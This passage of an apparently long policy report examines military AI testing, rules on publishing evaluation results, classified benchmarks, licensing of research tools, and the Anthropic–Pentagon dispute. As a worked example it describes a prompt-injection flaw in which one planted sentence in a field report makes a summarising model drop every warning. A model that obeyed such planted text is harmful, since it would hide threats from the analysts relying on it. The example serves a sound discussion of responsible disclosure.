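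Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the department's first joint AI centre, wants the government to combine the companies' results with its own tests. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that contain what a model has learned. With the weights, government testers could do much more than ask a model questions and record its answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

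Khlaaf thinks an independent assessor should check every part of a system. A professor who can only send questions to a model can't do that, even though she may be independent of its developer.

### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

Supporters of testing can reply that it should not wait for perfect methods. FAS argues that benchmarks can expose failures before a model is used in an operation and make fast purchasing more reliable. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves concede that a society may need years or decades to agree on thresholds. Armed forces will use many models in the meantime.

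The strength of this reply depends on what officials would do without the test. Suppose they would put a share *d* of the available systems into service, choosing blindly. With a test, they use every system that passes. If the test catches a share *c* of the flawed systems, it reduces the number of flawed systems in service only when

1 − *c* < *d*

If officials would use every system even without a test, *d* is 1, and a test that catches any flawed system is an improvement. If, without a test, they would be cautious and use only 40% of the systems, the test must catch more than 60% of the flawed ones to be an improvement. If it catches less than 60%, the confidence it creates does more harm than its warnings prevent.

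The calculation leaves out repairs and treats all flaws as equally serious. But it shows that "better than none" is a safe claim only if military use is close to inevitable. It also shows why a misleading test is dangerous. A crisis simulation without deadlines would have been such a test for GPT-5.2.

### Adoption and the test office

The use of AI for office work does seem close to inevitable. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models and can handle controlled unclassified information. More than 1.3 million people had used it within five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks too.

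These figures are headcounts, so they don't show how many people use the models for anything dangerous. Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work involves filling in forms and formatting documents. She welcomed the agreements but wanted staff trained to avoid automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

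The spread of GenAI.mil fits neither side of the argument well. Academics did not hold it back, and the department did not need AI Forge, which had barely begun, to clear the way. Anthropic was the only original supplier that the department excluded from the classified agreements, because of a dispute over limits on the use of its models in war and surveillance. There is no indication that a test result played any part.

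AI Forge could matter more for systems that need formal approval. DARPA, its sponsor, has said it hopes to speed up adoption and close a "mission-ready AI gap". That is good evidence of what DARPA wants, but not yet of what the research will do, because researchers who set out to make a system ready could find that it isn't.

The cuts to the department's operational test office are more troubling. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether new weapons and equipment work in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45, saying this would remove redundant work. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself" and pointed to a wider push for faster adoption without the established checks.

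She is probably right about the priorities. The office's staff are also among those best able to turn an outside researcher's warning into an official objection, so losing half of them makes academic findings easier to ignore. The effect on AI is harder to judge, because the armed services have their own testing organisations and the central office concentrates on major programmes. It might never have examined a chatbot for office workers.

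### Cases in which a test changed a decision

The clearest case of a test stopping an automated weapon is the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun that used radar and a computer to find and track its targets. In 1985, after realistic trials, the Defence Department's new test office judged that the gun did not adequately protect friendly troops. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion. The gun was not AI in the modern sense, and the people who tested it worked for the government.

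Recent cases are less decisive. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition system that had done well under familiar conditions. When the testers changed the viewing angle, its accuracy fell to perhaps 25%, but its confidence stayed at about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data and told the story as a warning, but he did not say that the Air Force had cancelled the system.

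In September 2025, an internal US Army memo rated a prototype battlefield network by Anduril, Palantir and other companies as "very high risk". The network was meant to support AI tools, but the Army could not control what each user saw or verify that the software was secure. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems, and it continued the programme. The review therefore changed a military system and removed an obstacle to using it. Its findings concerned ordinary software security, not an AI model's judgment.

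In all three cases, the testers examined the actual system the military was developing, and their findings reached people with authority over it. The crisis simulations, by contrast, tested commercial models in invented roles that no army has acknowledged giving them, so an official alarmed by the results might not have known which system to cancel. There is no comparable public case of an outside academic's finding stopping or altering a military AI system, and no public case of an academic's favourable result leading to a system's approval.

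The cases suggest only that testing can restrain the military when testers have access to the real system and someone with power over it is willing to act. An academic who wants such influence may have to work much more closely with the military than one who publishes simulations from a university, and give up some independence to do so.

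## Who may publish and read the results

An evaluator who works closely with an agency is more likely to reach the official who can withdraw a bad system, but she may not be free to tell anyone else what she found. In the United States, several rules govern what she can publish. They apply at different stages of a project, and some take effect before she has any results.

Suppose a university team tests a commercial language model that an intelligence agency uses to summarise field reports. The team finds that planting one harmless-looking sentence in a single report makes the model leave every warning out of its summary. The agency's analysts, the developer, and any hospital or bank that relies on the same model need to know this, but an enemy could use the same finding to hide an attack.

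### The 1985 directive and the contract

President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American university research. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control over the results, the funding agency must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. The agency may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

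This seems to leave the team free to publish, but the definition excludes "product utilization", or work on putting a finished product to use. A study of how planted sentences affect language models is probably fundamental research, but a trial of the agency's own installation, to decide whether analysts should keep using it, may not be. The directive is least likely to protect tests of the real system, which have the best record of changing military decisions.

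NSDD-189 is presidential policy, not a statute, and in a Defense Department contract the contracting officer has to apply it to each project. The department's standard disclosure clause forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without the officer's written approval. It exempts information that is already public, as well as projects that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, provided they involve no controlled defence information.

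The finding could therefore go unpublished even if no one judges it dangerous. If the officer never made the written determination, the team must ask permission to publish, and the officer may refuse or be slow to answer. A university working as a subcontractor has the same problem, because the main contractor must pass on similar restrictions.

Some pre-publication review clauses give the sponsor a few weeks to comment or to remove confidential information it supplied, which would delay the team's paper but not suppress it. Others require the sponsor's approval, which an agency embarrassed by the flaw could withhold indefinitely.

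AI Forge shows why a researcher should read the contract as well as the announcement. In its June request for information, DARPA describes the projects as fundamental research, but it also asks each university whether it can support research involving controlled unclassified information (CUI) and whether it can support classified work. A university that has been unable to sign a government subcontract within 30 days must also explain which terms cause the delay, and DARPA gives publication restrictions as an example.

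These questions are consistent with the label, since DARPA may only want to know what each university could do in a later project. But a university that defends its right to publish has to present that right as a cause of delay, and its reply goes into the programme's list of potential partners. DARPA prefers an open-source licence for finished work but doesn't require one, and findings shared within the forum aren't published, so a hospital using the flawed model might never hear about the flaw. A winning team would be wise to get the written determination before it starts work.

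### CUI, classification and export rules

Even if the project counts as open, part of the result may be controlled unclassified information (CUI). Federal rules apply that label to information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection. One category covers vulnerabilities in information systems. A flaw the team finds in the model could fall into it if the agency commissioned the test or gave the team details of its set-up. A professor who found the same flaw in the public version of the model, with no agency involved, could publish it without asking permission.

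Classification could keep more of the finding from being published. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. The eligible subjects include vulnerabilities of systems related to national security. The most sensitive fact is probably that this agency uses this model for this purpose. A careful official could classify only that fact and let the team publish a paper about planted sentences in general, but a more nervous one might classify everything. Classification could come halfway through the project, because agencies must keep reviewing their awards for possible classification under NSDD-189.

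Officials may not use either label to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. The rule is sound, but the people who apply it often work for the agency that made the mistake, and outsiders can hardly challenge the label on a document they have never seen.

Export rules can affect the team before it has any result to publish. Under American law, telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in the same laboratory. The results of fundamental research are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them. The team keeps the exemption if the sponsor reviews the work only to protect patents or its own confidential information, but loses it by accepting a clause that lets the sponsor block publication.

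Suppose a doctoral student from abroad wrote the software that found the flaw. Once the exemption is lost, the university must check whether she needs a licence to see her own team's results. Often she won't need one, because many civilian technologies require no licence for most countries, but the rules for military technical data are much stricter. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the exemption returns when the restriction on publication ends, which may be too late for a student who has had to change projects.

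### The classified benchmark of June 2026

A university can negotiate its own contract, but academics also rely on the government to publish the tests it runs itself. In 2026 the government became much less willing to publish them.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA leads the classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and had until 1 August to develop it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days to review a model. Ferren and Nguyen recount in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the White House pulled that draft over concerns about competition with China and settled on 30 days.

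The order does not define a "covered frontier model", and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources the benchmarking will have. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. Outsiders couldn't examine the rules of the tests or the scores. If an NSA test had uncovered the flaw in the model that summarises field reports, the NSA's director would have decided whether it was appropriate to tell the developer or any researchers.

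The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. CAISI, which the Department of Commerce had assigned to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, had published many of its assessments anyway.

Days after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt its public assessments while the government implemented the order. The centre continued to test models internally. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation. Officials also had CAISI remove an announcement of its May agreements with three developers. The announcement contained no test results, so its removal makes it harder to believe the only motive was to keep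 dangerous information from attackers.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves the administration to decide how much to publish.

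### A partial return to publication

CAISI started publishing again. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nine days after completing it. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. They updated that report on 12 August, and no later CAISI model assessment appears to be public. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre had stopped publishing its research by November, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre still issues guidance on methods, such as the November draft on uplift.

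The July reports also include American models, but mainly for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. The government was therefore willing to reveal how well American models can hack in a report where they came out ahead. In a 2025 NIST release, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying that "American AI dominates".

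A government can mislead people with accurate reports by choosing which ones they see. The public record covers rivals' weaknesses in detail but contains little about flaws in the models that American agencies use. That doesn't make the assessments propaganda. CAISI, for example, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it was released, and more resistant to hijacking than comparable models.

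The centre's silence probably has more to do with who leads the policy than with its new name. In late September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI became CAISSI, but the change does not oblige it to publish more or less. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments show the administration treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

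Scale AI published DualChem on 28 October under a research agreement with the centre that dates from February 2025, long before the halt, so its publication is not necessarily a sign of greater openness. FedScoop reported that the models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached about 67%. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern.

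The release shows that results from joint work with CAISSI can still reach the public through a partner. A university with a similar agreement might hope for the same treatment, but the government may be more comfortable with a partner publishing a general finding about chemistry than a serious flaw in a model that one of its agencies relies on.

### Reasons to keep a result secret

The strongest reason to withhold the team's finding is that an enemy could use it at once. Anyone who knew the exact sentence could plant it in a report, and the agency's analysts would see a normal-looking summary. A list of the intrusions a model can carry out raises the same problem.

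Defenders may also need more time than attackers because, as Ferren points out, finding a vulnerability is often easier than getting everyone to repair it. School districts and water treatment plants often struggle with basic security. Ferren doubts that secrecy can give defenders much time, though, since other models may soon match the abilities that the government is trying to contain.

Small disclosures can also reveal more when combined. In August 2026, it emerged that the Pentagon's operational test office had removed its public reports from its website, including some posted years earlier. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This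 worry is reasonable for new reports but much less convincing for old ones, because any serious adversary had years to download them.

Secrecy protects most when a finding is hard to rediscover. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building software attacks, which a criminal could learn by asking the model. Secrecy would protect more in the case of the planted sentence if the team needed months and thousands of trials to find it.

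Test questions also need protection because a model may have learned the answers to a public test. The GLM-5.2 report gives some evidence of this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in other languages, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests measure different skills, so leaked questions may not explain the larger gap. Even so, the PortBench result gave readers good reason to doubt Z.ai's claim that its model's coding ability was close to that of the best Claude models.

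### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't easily replicate a test they can't see. In the Kimi K3 report, UK AISI and CAISI disclose that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A reader can calculate from this that the true success rate is plausibly anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An official who is told only that the model is "capable" of such an attack, in a classified briefing, could miss that uncertainty.

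Published figures also help people catch mistakes. The two July reports give GLM-5.2 slightly different scores on ExploitBench, 21% and 24%. Different settings may explain this, but because both figures are public, an outside researcher can ask why they differ. Outsiders who can't see DualChem's questions can't check how many of the models' wrong answers are really errors in the test.

The people who design a test may be the last to notice errors in its design. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent reached the right result, such as a correctly booked flight. An agent can do that and still make a huge mistake on the way. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, very few people are in a position to find it.

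Secrecy also weakens public accountability. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and share the data with the public. The comparison is imperfect, because a published crash test doesn't help anyone cause an accident, but it shows what people lose when officials keep test results secret. The hospital in the example would keep trusting a model that the government knew was faulty.

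Congress loses information too. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested about the test office's missing reports, which help ensure that the military fixes dangerous defects. According to Military Times, the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, and Congress uses them in funding decisions. Members can still receive restricted versions, but they can't easily discuss them with an independent scientist or explain them to voters.

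### Delay, private questions and outside reviewers

In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the maker and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. The team could do the same, with a wait about as long as the delay Stanford allows a sponsor. The deadline presses the developer to act. Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench benefits from a similar delay, since its 41 tasks use past flaws in Chrome's software that already have fixes.

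Delaying publication works less well if the agency can't repair its copy of the model quickly. A developer may fix the public version while an older one stays in use on a classified network. The agency would then have a fair case for more time, but it should have to give reasons and accept a final date, because otherwise a sponsor could use delays to block publication altogether.

Keeping some questions private does more to prevent leaks than to build trust in the results. A tester can still publish a lot about its work, as CAISI does. It describes each benchmark, public or private, gives most scores with a margin of error, and explains how it ran the models. It also checked its set-up by reproducing some of the results that Z.ai had reported. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a platform in July that grades models on exclusive data. A government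 tester could go further by letting a few outside scientists inspect the private questions and report errors without releasing the questions.

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director has too much authority, because he both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors to check the classified tests. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

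This would probably catch technical mistakes, and it would give laboratories at two universities a part in the process. Liu says the centres have no stake in the outcome because they don't take money from the developers. But they depend on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The public would learn nothing unless the assessors could publish something, such as a yearly unclassified summary of how often they disagreed with the NSA, even if it named no models.

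Outside government, developers choose who checks their models. To solve this problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. A university team funded by such a body would have less reason to accept a sponsor's limits on publication.

Developers have secrets of their own to protect. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, want to match an evaluator's access to the needs of the test. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They distinguish three levels:

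- Black-box access lets an evaluator ask a model questions and read its answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to different words, and may allow further training.
- White-box access opens up everything, including the weights and training data.

More access allows a more thorough test but creates more risk. Hurel and colleagues list seven types of risk, including theft of the model and accidental exposure, and match them with precautions such as access that expires after a set time. In the example, a reviewer would need only black-box access to confirm that the planted sentence works, but she would probably need to look inside the model to find out why.

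The framework makes it harder for a developer to refuse all access on security grounds. It is narrower than Liu's proposal, though, because it covers companies' closed models and leaves out government evaluators. Google supported the project, and a company may well prefer rules on who gets access over rules on what those people can publish. Even with access, a confidentiality agreement could prevent the team from warning anyone.

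In the example, the team would do best to divide the finding. It could quickly publish the fact that planted sentences can suppress warnings, which would let other researchers test other models. It could give the exact sentence to the developer and the agency, and release it after the repair or a final deadline. The agency's name and its use of the model could stay classified. An enemy might still work out a similar attack from the general description, but publishing that description would warn the hospital without revealing the most useful details. The team would need to write these terms into its contract at the start, because an agency that has just learned of an embarrassing flaw has much less reason to agree to them.

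## What control researchers keep over the use of their work

Even a team that has secured its right to publish may lose control of what others do with its work. Suppose a university team builds a tool that tests whether an AI model can still tell an ambulance from an army truck in aerial photographs that have been tampered with. The tool consists of a set of photographs, a program that alters them, and a program that scores the model's answers. The team hopes the results will keep unreliable models off drones, but a contractor could use the same scores to train a model that is better at finding trucks.

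The tool would fit AI Forge's work on adversarial robustness. It might start as a proposal, become a funded project and be released publicly, then reach a defence contractor and finally a classified network. Along the way, the team can try to influence its use through the question they choose to study, the contract and the licence, or by holding back part of the tool and objecting publicly.

### Choosing the question and the data

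The team has the most freedom before it seeks funding. It could count only the errors that endanger ambulances, and leave out the well-camouflaged trucks that a targeting officer would most like a model to find. That would make the tool less useful for targeting, but it would still help, because a model that recognises ambulances more reliably mistakes fewer of them for trucks.

Choices about data may have a more lasting effect. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the hardware and software of AI are familiar, and that these systems are unique only in what they learn from data. They suggest that developers may have to remove personal information from training data to keep commercial models from contributing to surveillance and targeting. A testing team can apply the same idea by leaving out pictures of identifiable people. Someone else could add such pictures later but would have to collect them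 first.

A sponsor may prefer a tool that is easy to adopt. In its June request to universities, DARPA asked for evidence that their earlier research had moved into use, such as "integration into a Program of Record" (an established military purchasing programme with its own funding). A team that deliberately makes its tool unhelpful to such programmes will have less of this evidence to offer.

### What the government receives for its money

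Federal funding gives the government rights that the team can't withdraw. If the method for altering photographs is patentable, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 normally lets the university own the patent. In exchange, the government receives a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. An agency could therefore give the method to a missile manufacturer working under a government contract, and the university couldn't use its patent to stop this.

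Professors usually have even less control over their own inventions. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the US Supreme Court confirmed that an invention belongs first to its inventor, but universities generally require staff to sign their rights over to the university.

Most of the tool is software and pictures, for which copyright and contract terms matter more than patents. Under the Defense Department's standard clause for non-commercial software, the government's rights depend on who paid for the development:

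- If the government paid for everything, it receives unlimited rights. It may use, change and release the software for any purpose, and let anyone else do the same.
- If the government and the university shared the cost, the government may use the software for any government purpose and share it with contractors for that purpose. These rights normally become unlimited after five years.
- If the university or another private funder paid for everything, the government receives restricted rights, which limit how it may copy the software and whom it may show it to.

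A team could use the third rule by funding its most sensitive program with foundation money. The university would have to list that program in its proposal and mark it on delivery, since officials normally presume that unmarked software comes with unlimited rights. But restricted rights limit copying and disclosure, not purpose, so an agency with one properly marked copy can still use it to improve a targeting model. The clause lets the two sides negotiate special terms, but the government must receive at least restricted rights.

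Grants usually leave the copyright with the university, but they allow the government to use the work, and to authorise others to use it, for federal purposes, including national defence.

DARPA can also use a more flexible agreement, called an other transaction, to which neither the Bayh-Dole Act nor the standard clauses automatically apply. In such an agreement, a university could in principle negotiate a limit on how its work is used, but few universities have much bargaining power against an agency that can fund someone else. An AI Forge team negotiates with Riverside Research, which has to satisfy DARPA.

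### AI Forge and the MIT License

DARPA intends forum participants in its AI Forge programme to share the intellectual property from projects, preferably under liberal open-source terms such as the MIT License. It told universities that were unable or unwilling to accept a shared framework not to reply to its request. A team that wants control over later use of its work therefore has to decide before applying whether it can accept these terms.

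The MIT License lets anyone who obtains a copy of the licensed software use, change, distribute and sell it "without restriction", as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The author gives no guarantee that the software works. The licence is named after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but is unrelated to the institute's rules on secret research.

DARPA has good reasons to prefer open licences. AI Forge projects last only a year, and an open licence lets a contractor, a hospital or another university build on the result without hiring lawyers. It also prevents one AI company from taking a publicly funded test and keeping it from competitors. But the licence gives a foreign army the same permission as the hospital. The team can stop distributing the tool, but it can't recall copies others already have.

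DARPA might accept another licence, but probably not one that forbids military use, because the programme exists to serve defence and intelligence agencies.

### Licences that forbid some uses

Researchers without such funding can choose stricter terms. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke created the Hippocratic License in 2019 to bar uses that violate human rights, and its third version lets an author add clauses against military activities and mass surveillance. BigScience, a large research collaboration, released its BLOOM language model in 2022 with a list of forbidden uses. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and the technology company Meta also put use restrictions in licences for their work.

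| Licence | Military use | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| MIT License | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hippocratic License, version 3 | Forbidden if the author adds the clause | Mass surveillance forbidden if the author adds the clause |
| BLOOM licence | No general ban | Forbids some predictions about individuals in policing and immigration |
| Allen Institute licence for its Dolma training data (2023) | Forbids use for military weapons | Forbids military surveillance |
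| Meta's licence for its Llama models | Forbidden, with an exception for American defence agencies since November 2024 | Forbids espionage |

BLOOM's terms would let an air force use the ambulance tool. The Dolma terms would exclude weapons but might allow a logistics unit to test a model that counts its own trucks. None of the restrictive licences meets the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any field of activity.

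No court appears to have made a government comply with a ban on military or surveillance use. In the United States, a federal statute makes that very difficult. When the government, or a contractor acting with its authority, infringes a patent or copyright, the owner can sue the government for compensation but can't get a court order to stop the infringement.

Compensation may be small even when the military is found to have broken a software licence. The US Navy installed a 3D graphics program by the German company Bitmanagement on more than 400,000 computers without tracking its users as the licence required. The company sued and won, but a court awarded it only about $154,000, a small fraction of what it had sought. A university that gives its tool away might find it even harder to show a financial loss.

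Researchers have even less control over how foreign armed forces use their work. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Meta called this use unauthorised but could do little to prevent it, because anyone could download the model.

A restrictive licence may still influence organisations that follow licences voluntarily. A large contractor's lawyers might reject the ambulance tool because of one unusual clause, but a hospital's lawyers might do the same, and the team would then lose some of the uses it wanted. Restrictions don't always last, perhaps for this sort of reason. The Allen Institute, for example, moved Dolma to an ordinary open licence in 2024.

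### Holding part of the tool back

If the team releases its photographs under a licence, it relies on recipients to follow the terms. It could instead publish its method, keep most of the photographs, and test models on request. It would then see who was asking and could refuse. Withholding questions, as Scale AI does with DualChem, could give a university some control over use.

The arrangement works only if the customer is willing to bring its model to the university. An intelligence agency won't send a classified model to a campus, so it would ask for the photographs. If it had paid for them, it would probably have a right to them.

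Withholding also works badly when others can make a substitute. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that keeping model weights secret protects national security, partly because outsiders can copy a model's behaviour without the weights. A test can be easier to replace than a model, because once the team has described its method, an army with its own aerial photographs needs only some programmers to build a similar test.

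Researchers who stop working on a technology do not thereby stop others from building on what they have already released. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in pictures, while he was a doctoral student at the University of Washington with some funding from the US Navy. In February 2020 he said he had stopped computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and threat to privacy. He had already released his code freely, and other researchers published a fourth version of YOLO that April.

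### Where published research goes

It is hard to measure how often research is used in ways its authors would object to. The best evidence concerns computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* in *Nature* in 2025. They studied more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. They connected the two by looking for patents that cited the papers.

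The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Nature Asia reports that in a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. Some of the technology recognised faces, and some analysed homes, streets or offices. The United States and China produced far more of the papers behind surveillance patents than any other country. The researchers found that papers often described people as "objects", which made the link with surveillance harder to see.

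A citation in a patent is weak evidence of how anyone uses the research. Companies patent many things they never build, and a patent may cite a paper that its inventors didn't need. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance, which doesn't mean they are. The fivefold rise reported by Trinity College Dublin, Birhane's university, is in the number of papers, so the field's growth may explain part of it. The percentages come from a small sample, with a margin of error of roughly six to ten points.

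Other limits in the evidence could make the problem look smaller than it is. Police forces and armies can use a published method without patenting anything. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, points out that the research literature leaves out classified work and unpublished industry research.

Definitions also affect the result. CSET looked at English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 and counted only research on algorithms that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. It expects only a small part of computer vision to be relevant to any one use, and notes that people often use these algorithms for harmless purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs. Kalluri and colleagues use a much broader definition because they want to show how ordinary the analysis of people has become. That suits their purpose, but a university can't take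 the 90% as the chance that a given paper will help someone spy.

There appears to be no comparable study of AI tests. The computer-vision evidence is good reason for the ambulance team to expect uses outside research, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how likely military use is.

### JASON and the sensor barrier

Academics who do classified work have a better view of what happens to their ideas. JASON is a group of scientists, originally mostly physicists, who have advised the US government since 1960, often on classified problems. Its most controversial project shows that advisers may keep little control over their work even when a defence secretary listens to them.

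In the summer of 1966, JASON members and other academics studied the American bombing of North Vietnam for the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. They concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. As an alternative, they proposed a barrier against the movement of troops and supplies. Aircraft would drop sensors that detected footsteps and trucks, and other aircraft would attack whatever the sensors found. The plan called for some 20 million small mines a month and would cost about $800 million a year.

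McNamara adopted the idea, and an electronic barrier began operating in Laos at the end of 1967. Many of the scientists had hoped it would replace the bombing of North Vietnam, but President Johnson continued that bombing until late 1968, and the barrier's sensors helped direct a much heavier air campaign in Laos. Marines also used the sensors to aim artillery during the siege of Khe Sanh. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had helped lead the study, stopped working for the Pentagon in 1968 in protest at the war, but the barrier operated for several more years.

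The scientists' own plan included mines and cluster bombs, so they can't claim that someone turned a harmless tool into a weapon. But many of them found the plan acceptable on the condition that it would replace something worse, and that condition wasn't met. An agency could defeat the ambulance team's purpose in a similar way if it used the team's tool for measuring mistakes but ignored the advice to reject models that make them.

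Four JASON members got a better result from a question they chose themselves. Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and two colleagues were alarmed by talk of using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, so they wrote a secret study of the likely consequences. They concluded in 1967 that using the weapons would harm the United States more than help it. The United States did not use them, although there is no good evidence that the study was the reason. Still, a report on why a plan would fail is much harder to use for carrying out that plan than a barrier design is for building a barrier.

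### Restrictions held by a stronger party

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is a useful test of whether a firm contract could give a university more control over the use of its work, because Anthropic had far more bargaining power than a university. DefenseScoop reported that, among the original suppliers to GenAI.mil, only Anthropic's models were also part of the department's classified work.

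Anthropic's restrictions on military customers were fairly narrow. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department accepted these terms for a time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it one of the four AI contracts of summer 2025. But Anthropic could not see how the department used its Claude models and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

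In autumn 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training and testing had convinced the company that Claude was not safe for either use. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

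Amodei's first reason is similar to one an academic evaluator might give. The developer had tested its model, judged it unfit for a particular use and tried to bind the customer to that judgment.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, under two statutes.

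Eight other suppliers accepted the department's terms of "lawful operational use" in the classified agreements they signed in May. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the department had learned that relying on any one partner was irresponsible. Google's contract gives it no "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). As of September, the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

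### Two courts and two statutes

Courts have disagreed about much of the government's response. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The court also set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model after delivery, or that it planned to sabotage one. But it treated the department's freedom to choose another supplier as undisputed.

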